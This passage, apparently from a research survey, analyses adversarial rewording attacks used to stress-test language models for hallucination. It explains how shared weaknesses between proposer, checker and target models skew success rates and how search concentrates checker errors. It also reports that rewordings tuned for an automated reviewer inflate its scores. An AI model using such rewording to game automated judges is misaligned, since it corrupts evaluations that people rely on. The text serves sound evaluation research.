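All these methods use language models for work that would otherwise need people, and often use the same model for several tasks. In SECA, GPT-4.1-Nano proposes the rewordings and is also one of the targets, and the checker comes from the same model family. In the REALISTA study, GPT-5-Mini wrote the initial rewordings, rated the texts in the comparison with people and was also a target. HARDEN uses Claude Opus 4.8 to write the changes and to judge their correctness and realism.

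The attack can make the target look more robust than it is when the proposer or checker shares a weakness with the target. If the proposer and target both handle an unusual phrasing poorly, the proposer may never generate it, so the attack misses a real weakness. If the checker and target both misinterpret a faithful rewording, the checker rejects it and the attack misses a real failure.

The opposite error occurs when the proposer changes the meaning, the checker misses the change, and the target answers the new question correctly. The attack then counts a correct answer as a hallucination. This is likely when the proposer and checker share a weakness that the target lacks, so the risk grows as targets become stronger than checkers.

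The search makes this error more common than you would expect from the checker's ordinary accuracy. Suppose 5 of every 100 rewordings change the meaning, and the checker wrongly accepts a quarter of those. Without a search, about 1.3% of the accepted texts would be invalid. But a rewording that changes the question may make the chosen wrong option correct, which sharply raises the rewording's score. If 60% of the changed rewordings beat the best score so far and only 5% of the faithful ones do, about 14% of the accepted texts will be invalid.

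HARDEN runs its checker three times and takes the majority answer. This reduces random mistakes but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time. If each answer is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which was both their judge and a target, was biased when judging its own answers. Its judgments matched people's about as well on those answers as on GPT-5-nano's. Kaneko, by contrast, found that automated reviewers tended to give higher scores to abstracts that the same model had paraphrased. Rewordings tuned for one reviewer also raised the scores from others, though by less. The original abstracts scored 2.7 on average. The reworded ones averaged 4.2 to 4.5 with the reviewer used in the search and 3.2 to 3.8 with a different one.

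A checker from another developer would reduce the overlap, although models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. It would be more reliable to have people judge a random sample of the successful rewordings, without seeing the target's answer, and to correct the success rate for the share they reject. A sample of all the checked pairs would underestimate the checker's errors among the successful rewordings, because the search concentrates those errors there.
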